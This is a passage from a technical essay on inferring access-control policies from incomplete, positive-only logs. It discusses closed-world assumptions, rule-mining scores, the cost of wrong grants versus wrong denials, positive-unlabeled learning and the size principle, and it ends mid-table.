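The recording premise can fail even if everyone uses every permission. In Cotrini Jimenez's toy organization, Charlie should have a permission that the system fails to give him. However often he requests it, the system refuses, and a positive-only log does not record refusals. The closed-world assumption then leads to the wrong conclusion that the organization wants to deny him the permission.

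Correctness fails when the log contains misuse. Suppose a hospital lets every clerk open every patient's record and relies on them to open only those they need. A clerk looks up a neighbor out of curiosity, and the system allows and logs it. A miner that assumes correctness treats the lookup as permitted, and may produce a rule to cover it that lets clerks read the records of patients they have no dealings with.

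An administrator can filter out some misuse by ignoring requests that occur only once or twice, but this may also exclude the emergency account, which appears once if at all. Discarding rare entries improves correctness but reduces completeness, and an entry itself gives little indication of whether it records misuse or a rare legitimate request.

All three premises nearly hold in some settings. A backup program that copies the same 200 folders every night, for example, uses all its read permissions within a day. But a month of its log may contain no use of its permission to restore files, which it needs only after something has gone wrong.

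### Closing part of the log

An organization can apply the closed-world assumption to only some requests. It picks a set *C* of requests for which it believes the log is complete. Missing entries inside *C* count as denials, and missing entries outside *C* remain unknown, so the denials are *C* \ UP(*L*). This is the full closed-world assumption when *C* contains every possible request, and the open-world assumption when *C* is empty.

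One method for choosing *C* comes from research on knowledge bases, which are large collections of facts such as who is married to whom. In *AMIE* (2013), Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues set out to mine rules from these collections and use them to add missing facts. One such rule is that if a child's mother is married to a man, he is the child's father. The collections contain no negative facts and have many gaps. Like policy miners, the researchers wanted rules that predict true facts beyond the record, and they had no counterexamples for rejecting bad rules.

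The standard measure of a rule's quality, its confidence, is the share of its predictions that are already in the knowledge base. Galárraga and colleagues object that this measure does not distinguish "false" from "unknown". It penalizes a rule for every new fact it predicts, including the true ones they hoped to find.

Their alternative is the partial completeness assumption. If the knowledge base has at least one fact of a given kind about a subject, they assume that it has all the facts of that kind about that subject. If it has none, they assume nothing. For instance, if it records one birth date for a person, every other date counts as false for that person, but for somebody with no recorded date, every date remains possible. The new confidence measure is

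confidence = (predictions already in the base) / (predictions about subjects with at least one fact of that kind).

The same calculation works on a log. Suppose a ward has five nurses, and we are testing the rule that every nurse on the ward may open the medicine room. Dan started yesterday and Eva is on leave, so neither has opened any door.

| Nurse | Rooms opened in the log | Medicine room, closed world | Medicine room, partial completeness |
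|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Office, medicine room | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ben | Office, medicine room | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chloe | Office | Denied | Denied |
| Dan | None | Denied | Unknown |
| Eva | None | Denied | Unknown |

Two of the rule's five predictions are in the log, so its standard confidence is 2/5, or 40%. Partial completeness removes Dan and Eva from the denominator, which raises confidence to 2/3, or about 67%. Chloe still counts against the rule, although she may not have needed any medicines that week.

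The result depends on whether the miner treats each entry as a fact about the nurse or about the room. If it treats entries as facts about rooms, the two recorded visits to the medicine room lead it to treat the log as complete for that room, so Dan and Eva count as denials again and confidence falls back to 40%. Galárraga and colleagues choose between the two readings by functionality, the number of distinct subjects divided by the number of facts. For the five entries in the nurses' log, functionality is 3/5 if the subjects are nurses and 2/5 if they are rooms. Their method selects the reading with the higher functionality, so it would treat the entries as facts about nurses.

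Neither figure is close to 1, the value for something like a birth date. Each person has only one birth date, so one correct entry rules out all the others. But a nurse who may open the office is, if anything, more likely to have other permissions too, so one entry is poor evidence that the log contains them all.

Partial completeness works badly in the 48-user example, which has only one permission. Applied user by user, it produces no denials, because each user with an entry already has the only permission and everyone else stays unknown. Applied by permission, it treats all 32 users without an entry as denied, which is the same as the full closed-world assumption.

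An organization can also use what it knows about its own work to choose *C*, leaving out emergency accounts, recent hires and tasks that fall outside the logging period. It can't easily leave out the employee who has never heard of the video studio, because he has worked for the organization for years and his log looks as complete as anyone's. No choice of *C* removes misuse from the log.

Galárraga and colleagues also describe a method by Stephen Muggleton that does not use closure and instead treats randomly chosen facts as false. This is reasonable if nearly all possible facts are false. If a policy permits 2% of requests, about one in 50 randomly chosen requests would be wrongly labeled a denial. In the 48-user example, the organization wants to allow 28 users, so more than half of the random "denials" would be wrong.

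### "Not forbidden" and "expressly permitted"

Philosophers and legal theorists face a similar choice about acts that a body of rules does not mention. In *Deontic Logic*, the paper that founded the modern logic of obligation and permission, Georg Henrik von Wright took permission as the basic concept and defined a forbidden act as one that is not permitted. On that definition, every act is either permitted or forbidden.

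Von Wright later separated two senses of permission. An act is *weakly permitted* if no rule forbids it. *Obligation free choice and the logic of weakest permissions* summarizes his 1963 usage of *strongly permitted* as requiring an explicit permission. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* gives the example of a child whom nobody has forbidden to smoke. The child can't plausibly claim on that ground that somebody has permitted it.

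The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used the distinction to examine the maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. If "permitted" is meant in the weak sense, the maxim is true of every legal system but empty, since it means only that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden. If it is meant in the strong sense, the maxim is a substantial claim, and it is false wherever the law has neither forbidden an act nor expressly allowed it. A legislature can fill the gap by enacting a general rule for unmentioned acts, but the gap does not determine whether that rule should permit or forbid them.

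An express permission can conflict with a prohibition, but a weak permission can't, because it exists only where there is no prohibition. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2024) develops formal systems for both kinds of permission, and its example of a dilemma is a set of rules that both permits and forbids a trip to Paris.

Fail-safe defaults require strong permission, since the system refuses a request unless it finds a rule granting access. A workplace code of conduct usually lets employees do whatever it does not forbid. Both arrangements are coherent, and an organization may use the first for its computers and the second for its staff.

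A log entry shows that the system let somebody do something, perhaps because a manager approved it or perhaps because nobody had thought to prevent it. A request that isn't in the log may still be allowed by an explicit rule that nobody has used yet. A miner that treats the log as a list of express permissions and forbids everything else therefore adds two assumptions that are not in the log: that every logged action was expressly permitted, and that no unlogged one is.

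### What people infer from a few rules

Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, tested how people fill such gaps. They taught some participants only permissions and others only prohibitions, then asked about a case that the rules did not cover. They call it natural liberty when a participant treats the new case as allowed, and residual prohibition when a participant treats it as forbidden.

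People who learned prohibitions tended to treat the new case as allowed, and people who learned permissions tended to treat it as forbidden. The tendency was more consistent among those who learned prohibitions. In two studies, with 114 and 49 participants, the prohibition groups' answers differed significantly from chance (*p* < .001 and *p* = .017), but the permission groups' answers did not. Another study, with 93 participants, found a large difference between the two groups. It also included a group that learned both kinds of rules, whose answers were much closer to the prohibition group's than to the permission group's. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gaus found the same tendency to treat new acts as allowed, though it was weaker when the act might do harm.

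*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the basic experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns, where an older mouse teaches the others a rulebook with only two rules. Half the participants read rules that allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read rules that forbade both visits. Everyone then rated whether a mouse named Marky could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 after two permissions and 5.74 after two prohibitions.

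A separate group of 40 adults read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. Their average rating for the green barn was 4.02, not reliably different from the scale's midpoint of 3.5, although they tended to reject the idea that the visit was forbidden. Children aged four to six were stricter. After hearing two obligations, 23 of 33 said Marky could not go into the green barn. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said the same, and after two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said he could go. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 115 adults and 120 children, found that children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new cases until age five.

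A positive-only log resembles the permission-only condition, so an administrator reading one may also be inclined to treat everything else as forbidden. That inference is reasonable in the experiments. Gaus and Nichols explain that learners draw it because they assume the teacher knows the rules and chooses informative ones to teach. One participant reasoned that if the green barn were banned, there would have been a separate rule against it. The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion when the rules are permissions, because a teacher who wanted mice to use the green barn would have mentioned it.

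Nobody chooses log entries to teach the policy. Stegall and colleagues gave their participants rules, whereas a log would have shown them only where the mice had gone. If the mice visit the red and yellow barns every day but never the green one, the green barn may be forbidden, or it may contain no food.

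## Granting too much and granting too little

A program that mines a policy from the mice's visits must decide whether to admit them to the green barn, and either decision could be wrong. Admitting them to a forbidden barn is an over-assignment, and keeping them out of a permitted one is an under-assignment. To count these errors, a researcher must compare the mined policy with some reference, and the count depends heavily on which reference they choose.

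### Errors against the log and against the intended policy

Xu and Stoller compare the mined policy with the log. If *P* is the set of requests that the mined policy allows, then

over-assignments against the log = *P* \ UP(*L*)

under-assignments against the log = UP(*L*) \ *P*.

Anyone who has the log can compute these sets. An organization cares more about how far the policy departs from its intended policy *I*, which usually nobody has written down in full:

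over-assignments against the intended policy = *P* \ *I*

under-assignments against the intended policy = *I* \ *P*.

The table applies these definitions to five policies for the 48-user organization. All five allow every request in the log, so none has an under-assignment when measured against the log.

| Policy | Users allowed | Over-assignments against the log | Over-assignments against the intended policy | Under-assignments against the intended policy |
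|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the log | 16 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| All engineers; French managers and secretaries | 20 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| All French users; all engineers | 24 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Intended policy | 28 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 48 | 32 | 20 | 0 |

Cotrini Jimenez's algorithm produces the 20-user policy, which adds the four American engineers who have no entry in the log. These four grants count as over-assignments against the log, but the intended policy permits them. The intended policy has 12 over-assignments against the log, three times as many as the mined one, so a miner that only minimized this count would return a copy of the log.

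Under-assignments can mislead in the same way. If a mined policy doesn't allow the clerk's lookup of a neighbor's medical record, that counts as an under-assignment when the policy is compared with the log, but not when it is compared with the intended policy.

### A formula for the trade-off

Xu and Stoller combine both errors with the length of the rules in a single score, where lower is better:

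*Q* = size + *w*ₒ × |*P* \ UP(*L*)| / |*U*| + *w*ᵤ × freq(UP(*L*) \ *P*).

*Size* counts the elements in the rules, such as attribute values and operations. A rule that lets people add and read scores in the gradebook of any course they teach has size 4: one resource type, two operations, and one condition linking the user's courses to the gradebook's course. A rule that lists people by name grows with every name, so this term favors broad rules.

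The middle term counts over-assignments relative to the log and divides them by the number of users, |*U*|, so the same weight *w*ₒ can work for organizations of different sizes. It is the only term that penalizes a policy for letting every user perform every action.

In the last term, *freq* adds up the share of log entries that each omitted request accounts for. In a log of 1,000 entries, omitting a request that somebody made 100 times adds 0.1, and omitting a request made once adds 0.001, each multiplied by *w*ᵤ. Xu and Stoller include this term so that the miner can leave out entries that may record uses the organization should not have allowed. The term also gives only a small penalty for omitting a rare but legitimate request. The 2014 version of the paper had no such term and left noisy logs for future work.

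### Three log entries and one rule

Their worked example uses the gradebook rule above. The log has only three entries. A faculty member who teaches CS601 has added a score to the course's gradebook and read one there, and a student who is a teaching assistant for the course has added a score. The rule also lets the assistant read scores, but he has not done so yet.

The miner starts from the entry in which the faculty member adds a score. It looks for attributes that connect her to the gradebook and finds two: they belong to the same department, and she teaches the gradebook's course. It then builds two candidate rules that both require these connections:

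- Faculty and students may add scores.
- Faculty may add and read scores.

Together, the two candidate rules cover all three log entries and allow nothing else. The miner tries to merge them into one rule that lets faculty and students add and read scores, but it rejects the merged rule because it would also let the assistant read scores, which the log doesn't show. The miner then simplifies the two rules by dropping conditions. Without its conditions on position and department, the faculty rule becomes the original rule, and the other candidate becomes redundant.

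The recovered rule lets the assistant read scores, although the miner had just rejected the merged rule for allowing the same thing. Taken literally, the published pseudocode would block the simplification too, so the example seems to follow a less strict version. The formula does support the outcome. If every element counts equally, the two candidates have a combined size of 12, while the original rule has size 4 and one over-assignment against the log. The original rule therefore scores better as long as *w*ₒ is less than eight times the number of users.

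Some universities might let assistants enter marks but not read everyone's scores. The same three entries would fit that policy, which the two candidate rules express exactly. The miner finds the true rule here because it is shorter, but the log contains no evidence for preferring it.

### Results on artificial logs

Xu and Stoller tested the miner on logs they generated from known policies. They wrote four policies by hand, for a university, a health care provider, a project management system and an online video service, and generated others at random with 20 rules each. To compare a mined policy with the original, they divided the number of requests that both allow by the number that at least one allows, so identical policies score 1.

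A policy that only copies a 60% complete log scores 0.6, because it allows 60% of what the original policy allows and nothing else. The policies mined from such logs scored 0.95 on average. With complete logs, the miner recovered all four handwritten policies exactly, while Progol, a general system for learning logical rules from examples, scored between 0.37 and 0.93 on them.

Most of the remaining errors were wrong denials. When the logs were at least 60% complete, over-assignments against the original policy made up less than 3% of the mined policy. Under-assignments stayed below 5% for the handwritten policies, but for the randomly generated ones they did so only when the logs were at least 80% complete.

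These are good results for policies that the miner's rule language can express in a few short rules. Real policies may not be so simple, and Cotrini Jimenez found that the miner did badly on sparse real logs. The tests also use the original policy as both the implemented and the intended policy, so they can't show what happens when the two differ.

### A weight that depends on the answer

For these experiments, Xu and Stoller set the over-assignment weight to

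*w*ₒ = 50*c* − 15,

where *c* is the log's completeness. The weight rises from 15 for a log that is 60% complete to 35 for a complete one. A rising weight makes sense, because the more complete a log is, the fewer of its missing requests are permitted. But a real log does not reveal *c*, and Xu and Stoller give no derivation for the numbers 50 and 15.

The 48-user example shows how much *c* can matter. Its log is 80% complete when measured against the implemented policy and about 57% complete against the intended one, which gives weights of 25 and about 13.6. The table shows each policy's score under both weights.

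| Policy | Size | Over-assignments against the log | Score if *c* = 80% | Score if *c* = 57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the log | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| All engineers; French managers and secretaries | 6 | 4 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| All French users; all engineers | 4 | 8 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Intended policy | 6 | 12 | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| Everyone | 1 | 32 | 17.7 | 10.0 |

With completeness set to 80%, the policy that Cotrini Jimenez's algorithm produces scores best, and it grants nothing the organization wants to refuse. At 57%, the best-scoring policy also admits the four French technicians, whom the organization wants to refuse. The switch happens at about 78%. The correct figure for the intended policy, 57%, therefore leads to a worse choice than the implemented policy's 80%. A lower completeness figure means that more permitted requests are missing from the log, but it doesn't identify them, so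 the formula adds whichever requests make the rules shortest.

Below 30% completeness the weight turns negative, and every over-assignment would improve the score. Xu and Stoller did not test logs that incomplete.

They did test wrong estimates of *c*, varying the estimate from 70% to 90% for logs that were really 80% complete. The similarity between the mined and original policies varied by 0.04 for the university and 0.02 for health care, and did not change for project management. They conclude that a rough estimate is enough. The test supports this for errors of up to ten percentage points, on three handwritten policies, but an organization with no list of its permitted requests could easily make a larger error.

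A later paper by Bui, Stoller and Li, *Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies from Incomplete and Noisy Data*, casts doubt on the penalty. It compared the penalty with a simple cutoff, which accepts a rule if no more than a fixed share of the requests it allows is missing from the log. Across three policies, the mined policies had an average similarity to the originals of 0.97 with the cutoff and 0.89 with the penalty. Bui and colleagues had expected the penalty to work better because it depends on the exact number of added requests. They now think the cutoff did better because a miner should add the right requests, not necessarily the fewest.

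The cutoff also depends on how complete the log is. If a log is 70% complete, about 30% of what a correct rule allows will typically be missing from it, so a cutoff of 10% would reject many correct rules. In Bui and colleagues' worked example, the miner recovers the true rule only if the cutoff is at least a third.

### How sure a miner should be before it grants

None of these methods considers that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a request is missing from the log, and there is a probability *p* that the organization wants to allow it. Let *C*_over be the cost of a wrong grant and *C*_under the cost of a wrong denial. Then

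expected cost of granting = (1 − *p*) × *C*_over

expected cost of denying = *p* × *C*_under.

Granting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × *C*_over < *p* × *C*_under, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_over / (*C*_over + *C*_under).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the miner should grant a request whenever it is more likely than not to be permitted. If a wrong grant is 20 times as harmful as a wrong denial, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 0.95, and the miner should refuse many requests that are probably fine. For example, it should deny all of 100 requests that each have a 90% chance of being permitted. If a wrong denial counts as one unit of harm, denying them all would produce about 90 units, while granting them all would produce about 10 wrong grants, or 200 units.

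Estimating *p* requires some idea of why the request is missing. The costs are also hard to estimate, and they vary between requests. Suppose a wrong grant has a one in 1,000 chance each year of leading to misuse that costs $2 million, so its expected cost is $2,000 a year. If a wrong denial takes $100 of an administrator's time to fix, once that year, the cost ratio is 20 to 1 and the threshold is 0.95.

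Doctors need the hospital's emergency account about once in ten years. If a refusal at that moment would do $1 million of harm, a wrong denial costs $100,000 a year on average. The threshold falls to 2,000/102,000, or about 0.02, so the miner should keep the account even if there is only a 2% chance that the hospital wants it. Xu and Stoller's formula can't treat this account differently because it gives every over-assignment the same penalty, even the correct ones.

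### Is a wrong denial the safer mistake?

Cotrini Jimenez argues that a policy miner should deny requests when it is unclear whether they should be permitted. As in Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults, the first reason is that people report wrong refusals, but wrong grants are harder to detect. An attacker may use a wrong grant to read confidential data or gain further privileges. Requests missing from the log are also infrequent, so the administrator will have few wrong denials to fix. Cotrini Jimenez concedes in the thesis that fixing them by hand takes time and makes the policy convoluted.

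People don't always report a wrong denial. In the 48-user example, the original system refused the permission to 16 people who should have had it (eight American engineers and eight American secretaries), and only four of the engineers complained. The other 12 have never asked, perhaps because they don't need the permission or have heard from a colleague that asking is pointless.

Some users who are wrongly denied access work around the denial instead of reporting it. A secretary who can't open a folder may borrow a colleague's password, and the log will then show the colleague opening it. Or she may do the job more slowly without the folder. Either way, the administrator doesn't learn of the problem, and a log of only permitted actions won't show her opening the folder. A policy later mined from that log is likely to deny her the permission again.

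In an emergency, a complaint about a missing permission comes too late. If a doctor can't open a patient's record at night and reports the problem in the morning, an administrator can fix it in five minutes, but the patient may already have come to harm.

People rarely report wrong grants. Those who have a permission they shouldn't have may not know about it, and those who do know have little reason to mention it. Cotrini Jimenez suggests that administrators look for wrong grants by comparing the mined policy with the implemented one to find permissions that people hold but rarely use. An administrator can then remove a wrong grant before anyone misuses it, although the comparison will also flag the emergency account.

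The thesis cites a 2018 report by the telecommunications company Verizon to show how serious wrong grants are. The report found that 54% of health care data breaches involved insiders. This is evidence that insiders are dangerous, but it does not measure how many of them used permissions they should not have had. A nurse who sells records she needs for her job is also an insider, and a mined policy could not stop her without keeping her from doing her job.

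The argument from infrequency works for any single request, but small chances add up. If an organization permits 10,000 requests that are missing from the log, and each has a 1% chance of being made in a given month, the administrator should expect about 100 wrong refusals a month. Some requests, like those for the accountant's year-end closing, are also missing only temporarily.

Denying doubtful requests is a sensible default for routine permissions, provided staff know whom to ask and get a quick answer. It is a poor default for emergency access, because one wrong denial may do more harm than years of wrong grants.

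Cotrini Jimenez goes further and argues that researchers should penalize a miner for a grant that the log doesn't support, even if the intended policy allows it. In the 48-user example, nothing in the log shows that the organization wants to allow the American secretaries and refuse the French technicians. A comparison with the intended policy would reward a miner that happened to admit only the secretaries.

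This is a fair objection to testing a miner on one organization, but lucky and unlucky guesses should balance out over many. A miner that guesses will admit groups like the technicians about as often as groups like the secretaries, and a comparison with the intended policies will count those errors against it. One drawback of penalizing every unsupported grant is that it also penalizes a miner with good outside evidence, such as a job description, about a group with no log entries.

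### Scoring both errors on a real log

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, scored both errors without knowing the intended policy. They used 4.7 million log events covering 38 people over 16 months at a software company that runs on Amazon's cloud. The company had an "allow all" style of policy, so the log mostly reflects what people chose to do and gives little evidence of what the company wanted to forbid.

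As their reference, Sanders and Yue took what people did next. They mined a policy from one stretch of the log, usually 30 days, and tested it on the period that followed. If the policy granted something that nobody used in that later period, they counted a false positive. If it denied something that somebody tried to do, they counted a false negative. They then calculated two rates:

true positive rate = granted and used / (granted and used + denied but attempted)

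false positive rate = granted but unused / (granted but unused + denied and unused).

A low true positive rate means that the policy grants too little, and a high false positive rate means that it grants too much.

Their miner picks rules one at a time. A candidate's score rises with the share of the remaining log entries it covers and falls with how much it grants beyond those entries, measured as a share of everything anyone could possibly do. A weight ω sets how much the second share counts. Both shares lie between 0 and 1 whatever the size of the log, so ω is easier to set than a weight on raw counts.

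Sanders and Yue varied ω and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. They summarized each curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect method. Their scoring method reached 0.9993, compared with 0.9922 for the rule score that Xu and Stoller published and 0.9983 for the slightly different one in Xu and Stoller's code.

They also compared their miner with a simple role-based program that nearly copies the log, granting the permissions people used during the observation period. The area was 0.9973 for their miner and 0.9269 for the role-based program. With 30 days of data, the attribute-based miner correctly granted more permissions than the role-based program did with 120 days. It also granted fewer permissions that went unused than the role-based program did with three days. Generalizing from the log worked much better than copying it, as in Xu and Stoller's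 experiments, but this log was real.

The near-perfect areas are partly due to how the rates are calculated. Sanders and Yue described each event by 15 attributes, including the user's location and browser, which gave 510 million possible combinations. A false positive rate of 1% therefore means that the policy grants about 5 million combinations that nobody used. One permission covers many locations and browsers, so these amount to fewer than 5 million separate permissions, but the rate still makes a lot of excess access look small.

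The true positive rate counts every event, so frequent actions dominate it. The log averages about 290,000 events a month, so refusing one emergency request in a month would lower a policy's true positive rate for that month by about 0.0003 percentage points. Granting emergency access would count as a false positive in every test period without an emergency.

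## When the absence of a request counts as evidence

A miner that weighs the harm of both errors needs an estimate of how likely it is that a request missing from the log is permitted. The request's absence should lower that probability, and should lower it more the likelier the request was to appear if permitted. If the nurses who may open a medicine room do so every day, a nurse who hasn't opened it all month probably isn't allowed to. But a month without an entry for the hospital's emergency account is almost no evidence that using it is forbidden, because the account is rarely needed.

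### Updating on a missing entry

Let *p* be the probability that a request is permitted, before anyone looks at the log. Let *q* be its exercise probability, the chance that a user who holds the permission uses it at least once during the logging period. Assume for now that forbidden requests never enter the log. A request can then be missing because it is permitted and nobody made it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or because it is forbidden, which has probability 1 − *p*. The two add up to 1 − *pq*, so by Bayes' theorem

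P(permitted | missing) = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

| Exercise probability *q* | Result if *p* = 0.3 | Result if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because a missing entry multiplies by 1 − *q* the odds that the request is permitted. The odds fall to zero at *q* = 1, which is the closed-world assumption, and don't change at *q* = 0. The accountant's permission to close the books at year end has *q* = 0 in a log that runs from January to November, and so does the employee's permission to use a video studio they have never heard of.

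A longer log raises *q* only if the need for the permission recurs. If a user needs a permission at random times, on average λ times a year, then *q* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*) over *T* years. For an emergency account that doctors need once in ten years, a year without an entry lowers a probability of 0.3 only to 0.28, and ten years lower it to 0.14. With the costs in the earlier example, the hospital should keep the account until the probability falls below about 0.02, which would take about 31 years without use.

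If the question is about the intended policy, *q* is instead the chance that a request the organization wants to allow is logged as a grant. That chance is zero for anyone the system wrongly refuses, such as the American secretaries in the 48-user example, so their missing entries are no evidence about what the organization wants.

Misuse also weakens the evidence from a missing entry. If a forbidden request has a chance *r* of entering the log and a permitted one has a chance *q*, a missing entry multiplies the odds that the request is permitted by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*). When clerks are as likely to open records out of curiosity as for their work, *r* equals *q* and a missing entry leaves the odds unchanged.

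### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name positive-unlabeled learning. The learner has some examples known to be positive and many that could be either positive or negative. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) mentions records of where people have seen a species, which don't show whether it also lives elsewhere.

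Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out a simple correction. Each example has features *x*, a true class *y* (1 if positive) and a mark *s* (1 if labeled). For an access log, *x* would be the attributes of the user and the resource, *y* = 1 would mean that the request is permitted, and *s* = 1 that it appears in the log. An ordinary classifier trained to tell logged requests from unlogged ones estimates P(*s* = 1 | *x*). Elkan and Noto assume that every positive example has the same chance *c* of receiving a label, whatever its features. Then P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *c* × P(*y* = 1 | *x*), and so

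P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *x*) / *c*.

Suppose 100 nurses have identical attributes and 24 of them have opened the medicine room. If *c* is 0.4, then 0.24/0.4 = 60% of the nurses may open it. Of those 60 nurses, 36 have no entry. Since 76 nurses have no entry in total, each of them has a 36/76 = 47% chance of being permitted. The formula for a missing entry gives the same answer with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4. Elkan and Noto use this probability to train a second classifier, in which each unlabeled example appears twice, here as a positive with weight 0.47 and as a negative with weight 0.53.

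They estimate *c* by averaging the first classifier's output over labeled examples held back from training. In an artificial test where the true value was 0.2, only 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.1928. Their methods also did better than the best earlier method at finding proteins that belonged in a specialized database but were missing from it.

The estimate of *c* also assumes that the features of a labeled example guarantee it is positive. If they don't, the result can be wrong, as it is for the nurses. The classifier gives 0.24 for every nurse, so the average is also 0.24. Dividing by it gives each nurse a probability of 1, which implies that all 100 nurses may open the room.

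### Telling permission from use

The log shows only the product *pq* = 0.24 for the nurses. Many pairs of *p* and *q* have that product, and they have very different implications for the 76 nurses without an entry.

| Share permitted (*p*) | Exercise probability (*q*) | Chance that a nurse with no entry is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 21% |
| 60% | 40% | 47% |
| 100% | 24% | 100% |

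All four rows predict the same log equally well, and adding more nurses wouldn't help distinguish them. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) makes the general point about medical data. If the chance of a label varies with the features, multiplying one of the model's two functions by a constant and dividing the other by it doesn't change how well the model fits, and neither does swapping the two functions.

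Counting how often each nurse opened the room can partly help to estimate *q*. Suppose every permitted nurse opens the room at the same average rate and at random times. If *q* is 0.4, about 18 of the 24 nurses in the log should appear exactly once, and if *q* is 0.6, about 15 should. With so few nurses, that difference could easily be due to chance. The method works better at the extremes. If all 24 have opened the room dozens of times, almost every permitted nurse would have an entry. But this assumes that the nurses have similar habits, and we can infer little about a nurse who mostly does paperwork from one who opens the room every day.

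Bekker and Davis list other assumptions that would make it possible to estimate *c*. The most practical one for an organization is that it already knows a group whose members are all positive. If every nurse on one ward may open the medicine room and 40% of them have done so, then *c* is 0.4. The organization can use that figure for other wards if permitted nurses there are equally likely to open the room.

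### Why a log is not a random sample of permissions

The assumption that all positives are equally likely to be labeled is called "selected completely at random". *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* still describes it as standard. Bekker and Davis say that it is often reasonable when researchers collect the positive examples separately, but that it is popular because it makes the problem solvable with ordinary classifiers.

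Access logs violate this assumption because people use some permissions more often than others, depending on their work. A nurse opens the medicine room more often than the archive, though she may enter both. Even the artificial logs that Xu and Stoller generated violate it. For their larger tests, they made the most popular resource 25 times as likely to appear as the least popular, and the most active user three times as likely as the least active. Two requests permitted by the same rule could therefore differ in likelihood by a factor of up to 75. Xu and Stoller chose these ratios rather than measuring them, but equal use of every permission would be much less realistic.

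The 48-user example shows what happens if a miner applies the correction anyway. Only 16 of the 28 users the organization wants to allow appear in the log, so *c* is about 0.57. All the French engineers appear, so each gets a probability of being permitted of 1 divided by 0.57, or 175%. None of the American secretaries appears, so their estimated probability is zero whatever *c* is. A classifier could do better by extrapolating from American engineers and French secretaries, but dividing by *c* doesn't help it do so.

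A weaker assumption, confusingly named "selected at random", lets the chance of a label depend on the features. Researchers call this chance the propensity score,

*e*(*x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y* = 1),

which is the exercise probability *q* for a request with features *x*. Bekker and Davis note that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on income and on how bad the symptoms are. Under this assumption P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *e*(*x*) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*), and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) rearranges the equation to calculate the propensity from the other two probabilities. A miner can't do this, because P(*y* = 1 | *x*) is what it wants to find out.

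Several methods try to estimate both. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, assume that labeling depends on only some attributes. Their program alternates between estimating which unlabeled examples are positive and updating its two functions. It outperformed methods that assume equal propensities. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, found that allowing for biased labels improved classifiers even without information about how the bias arose.

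Restricting which attributes can affect labeling only partly resolves the ambiguity, although *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* describes it as resolving it. For the nurses, the restriction might be that use depends only on a nurse's shift, while permission depends on both shift and job. This prevents swapping the two functions but not rescaling them. Doubling every nurse's probability of being permitted and halving every probability of using a permission still predicts the same log, as long as no probability exceeds 1. The miner therefore needs another restriction as well, such as a group whose permissions are already known.

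Another approach gives more weight to positives that were unlikely to receive a label. *PUe* (2026) estimates propensities with a neural network and weights each labeled example by the inverse of its propensity, so a logged request with a propensity of 0.1 counts about ten times as much as one with a propensity of 1. This could correct for permissions that appear in the log only a few times. It can't help with a group with no entries, because there is nothing to weight.

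Researchers can avoid estimating propensities if they assume the propensities follow a certain pattern. Bekker and Davis's survey includes the assumption that the more clearly positive an example is, the more likely it is to have a label. Ranking requests by how likely they are to appear in the log would then also rank them by how likely they are to be permitted. This might hold for everyday permissions, but the doctor on duty hardly ever uses the emergency account despite being clearly entitled to it. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* criticizes existing assumptions of this kind as too restrictive and proposes a more general one.

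### The size principle

We can use missing entries to compare whole policies as well as to judge single requests. The 48-user log has entries for 12 of the 16 French users, all but the four technicians. The permission may belong to all 16 or only to the 12 who aren't technicians.

Suppose each entry is an independent random draw from the French users who hold the permission. A particular sequence of 12 entries has probability (1/12)^12 under the narrower policy and (1/16)^12 under the broader one. The log therefore favors the narrower policy by a factor of

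(16/12)^12 ≈ 32.

According to the size principle, a narrower policy makes each entry it permits more likely because it spreads its probability over fewer people. Its advantage over a broader policy grows as such entries accumulate.

Independent draws could pick the same person twice, but the log shows 12 different people. If we instead draw 12 distinct users, there is only one possible set under the narrower policy and 1,820 equally likely sets under the broader one, so the factor is 1,820. In other words, if all 16 French users were equally likely to use the permission, the chance that the four missing people would be exactly the four technicians is 1 in 1,820.

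A third possibility is that each permitted user independently appears with probability *q*. The 12 entries are then equally likely under both policies, but under the broader one, the probability that all four technicians are missing from the log is (1 − *q*)^4.

| How the entries arise | Factor favoring "French non-technicians" |
|---|---|
| 12 independent draws, repeats possible | 32 |
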